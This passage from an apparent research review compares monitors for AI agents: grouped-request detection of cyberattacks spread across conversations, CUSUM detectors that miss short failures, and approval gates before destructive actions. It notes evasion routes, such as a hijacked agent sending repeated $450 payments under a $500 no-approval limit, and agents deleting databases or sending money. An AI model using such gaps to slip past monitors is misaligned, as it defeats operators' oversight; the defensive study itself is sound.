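Unlike a CUSUM, this method accumulates evidence without an allowance or reset, and the order of the scores does not matter. As a group receives more requests, the sum of its highest scores cannot fall unless the monitor removes old examples. The researchers had a related problem during two months of adversarial testing, when ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. They now remove duplicates and show the second model only the most suspicious examples. They chose the thresholds on held-out data, so the method has no guaranteed ARL0.

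The researchers mixed 50 simulated cyberattacks, each spread over many conversations, with ordinary traffic from coding and web agents. The table compares their monitor with a standard one that reads one conversation at a time. An attack counts as caught if a monitor refuses any of the attack's harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
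|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouped requests | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouped requests | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, more sensitive | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Grouped requests, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Grouping requests gave better results at both traffic levels, though the task became harder as harmless traffic grew. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the more sensitive grouped monitor had a detection time of 25.4 harmful steps. The standard monitor had a detection time of 37.2 steps at a setting that caught 68.3% of attacks. Brown and colleagues use the full length of a missed attack as its detection time, so part of this difference arises because the grouped monitor caught a higher share of attacks.

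About 99% of requests took almost no longer than with the standard monitor, because few reached the second model. False alarms are a larger obstacle than delay. At a rate of 4.3%, the monitor is better suited to choosing cases for review than to blocking users.

### Too few actions for an alarm

All of these detectors do better when they have more observations after the trouble begins. Dubey compared the CUSUM monitor with one that evaluates each step separately, using 1,002 runs with inserted faults. When at most three steps remained after the fault, the CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher. When nine or more steps remained, it was 40 points higher. The two monitors also measure surprise differently, so accumulating evidence across steps may not explain the whole gap.

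Many runs end before that advantage appears. In AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another research group, 61% of failures ended within three steps of the first error, and only 7% continued for nine steps or more. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the CUSUM monitor caught 51% of the long failures, none of the shortest, and just under 5% of all failures.

Lowering the threshold cannot solve this problem when the first harmful action is irreversible, because even an alarm on the first violation comes after the agent has sent the money or deleted the database. Singh therefore argues that detecting a harmful action afterward cannot replace a trusted constraint on the action itself. For severe actions, the operator needs a rule that runs before the action and can block it regardless of the accumulated score.

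*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) demonstrates such a rule with an agent that responds to computer incidents. Before any destructive repair, the monitor checks for a valid and recent approval, which the language model cannot supply itself. The monitor blocked the repair when the approval was missing or out of date, and allowed it when the approval was valid. The demonstration consisted of four scripted runs, so it shows how the rule works but not how reliable it would be in practice.

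Such a rule covers only the actions that someone thought to restrict. If the rule lets an agent pay up to $500 without approval, a hijacked agent could send $450 repeatedly. The rule would allow each payment, but a CUSUM could raise an alarm after several if the judge scored each one slightly above normal.
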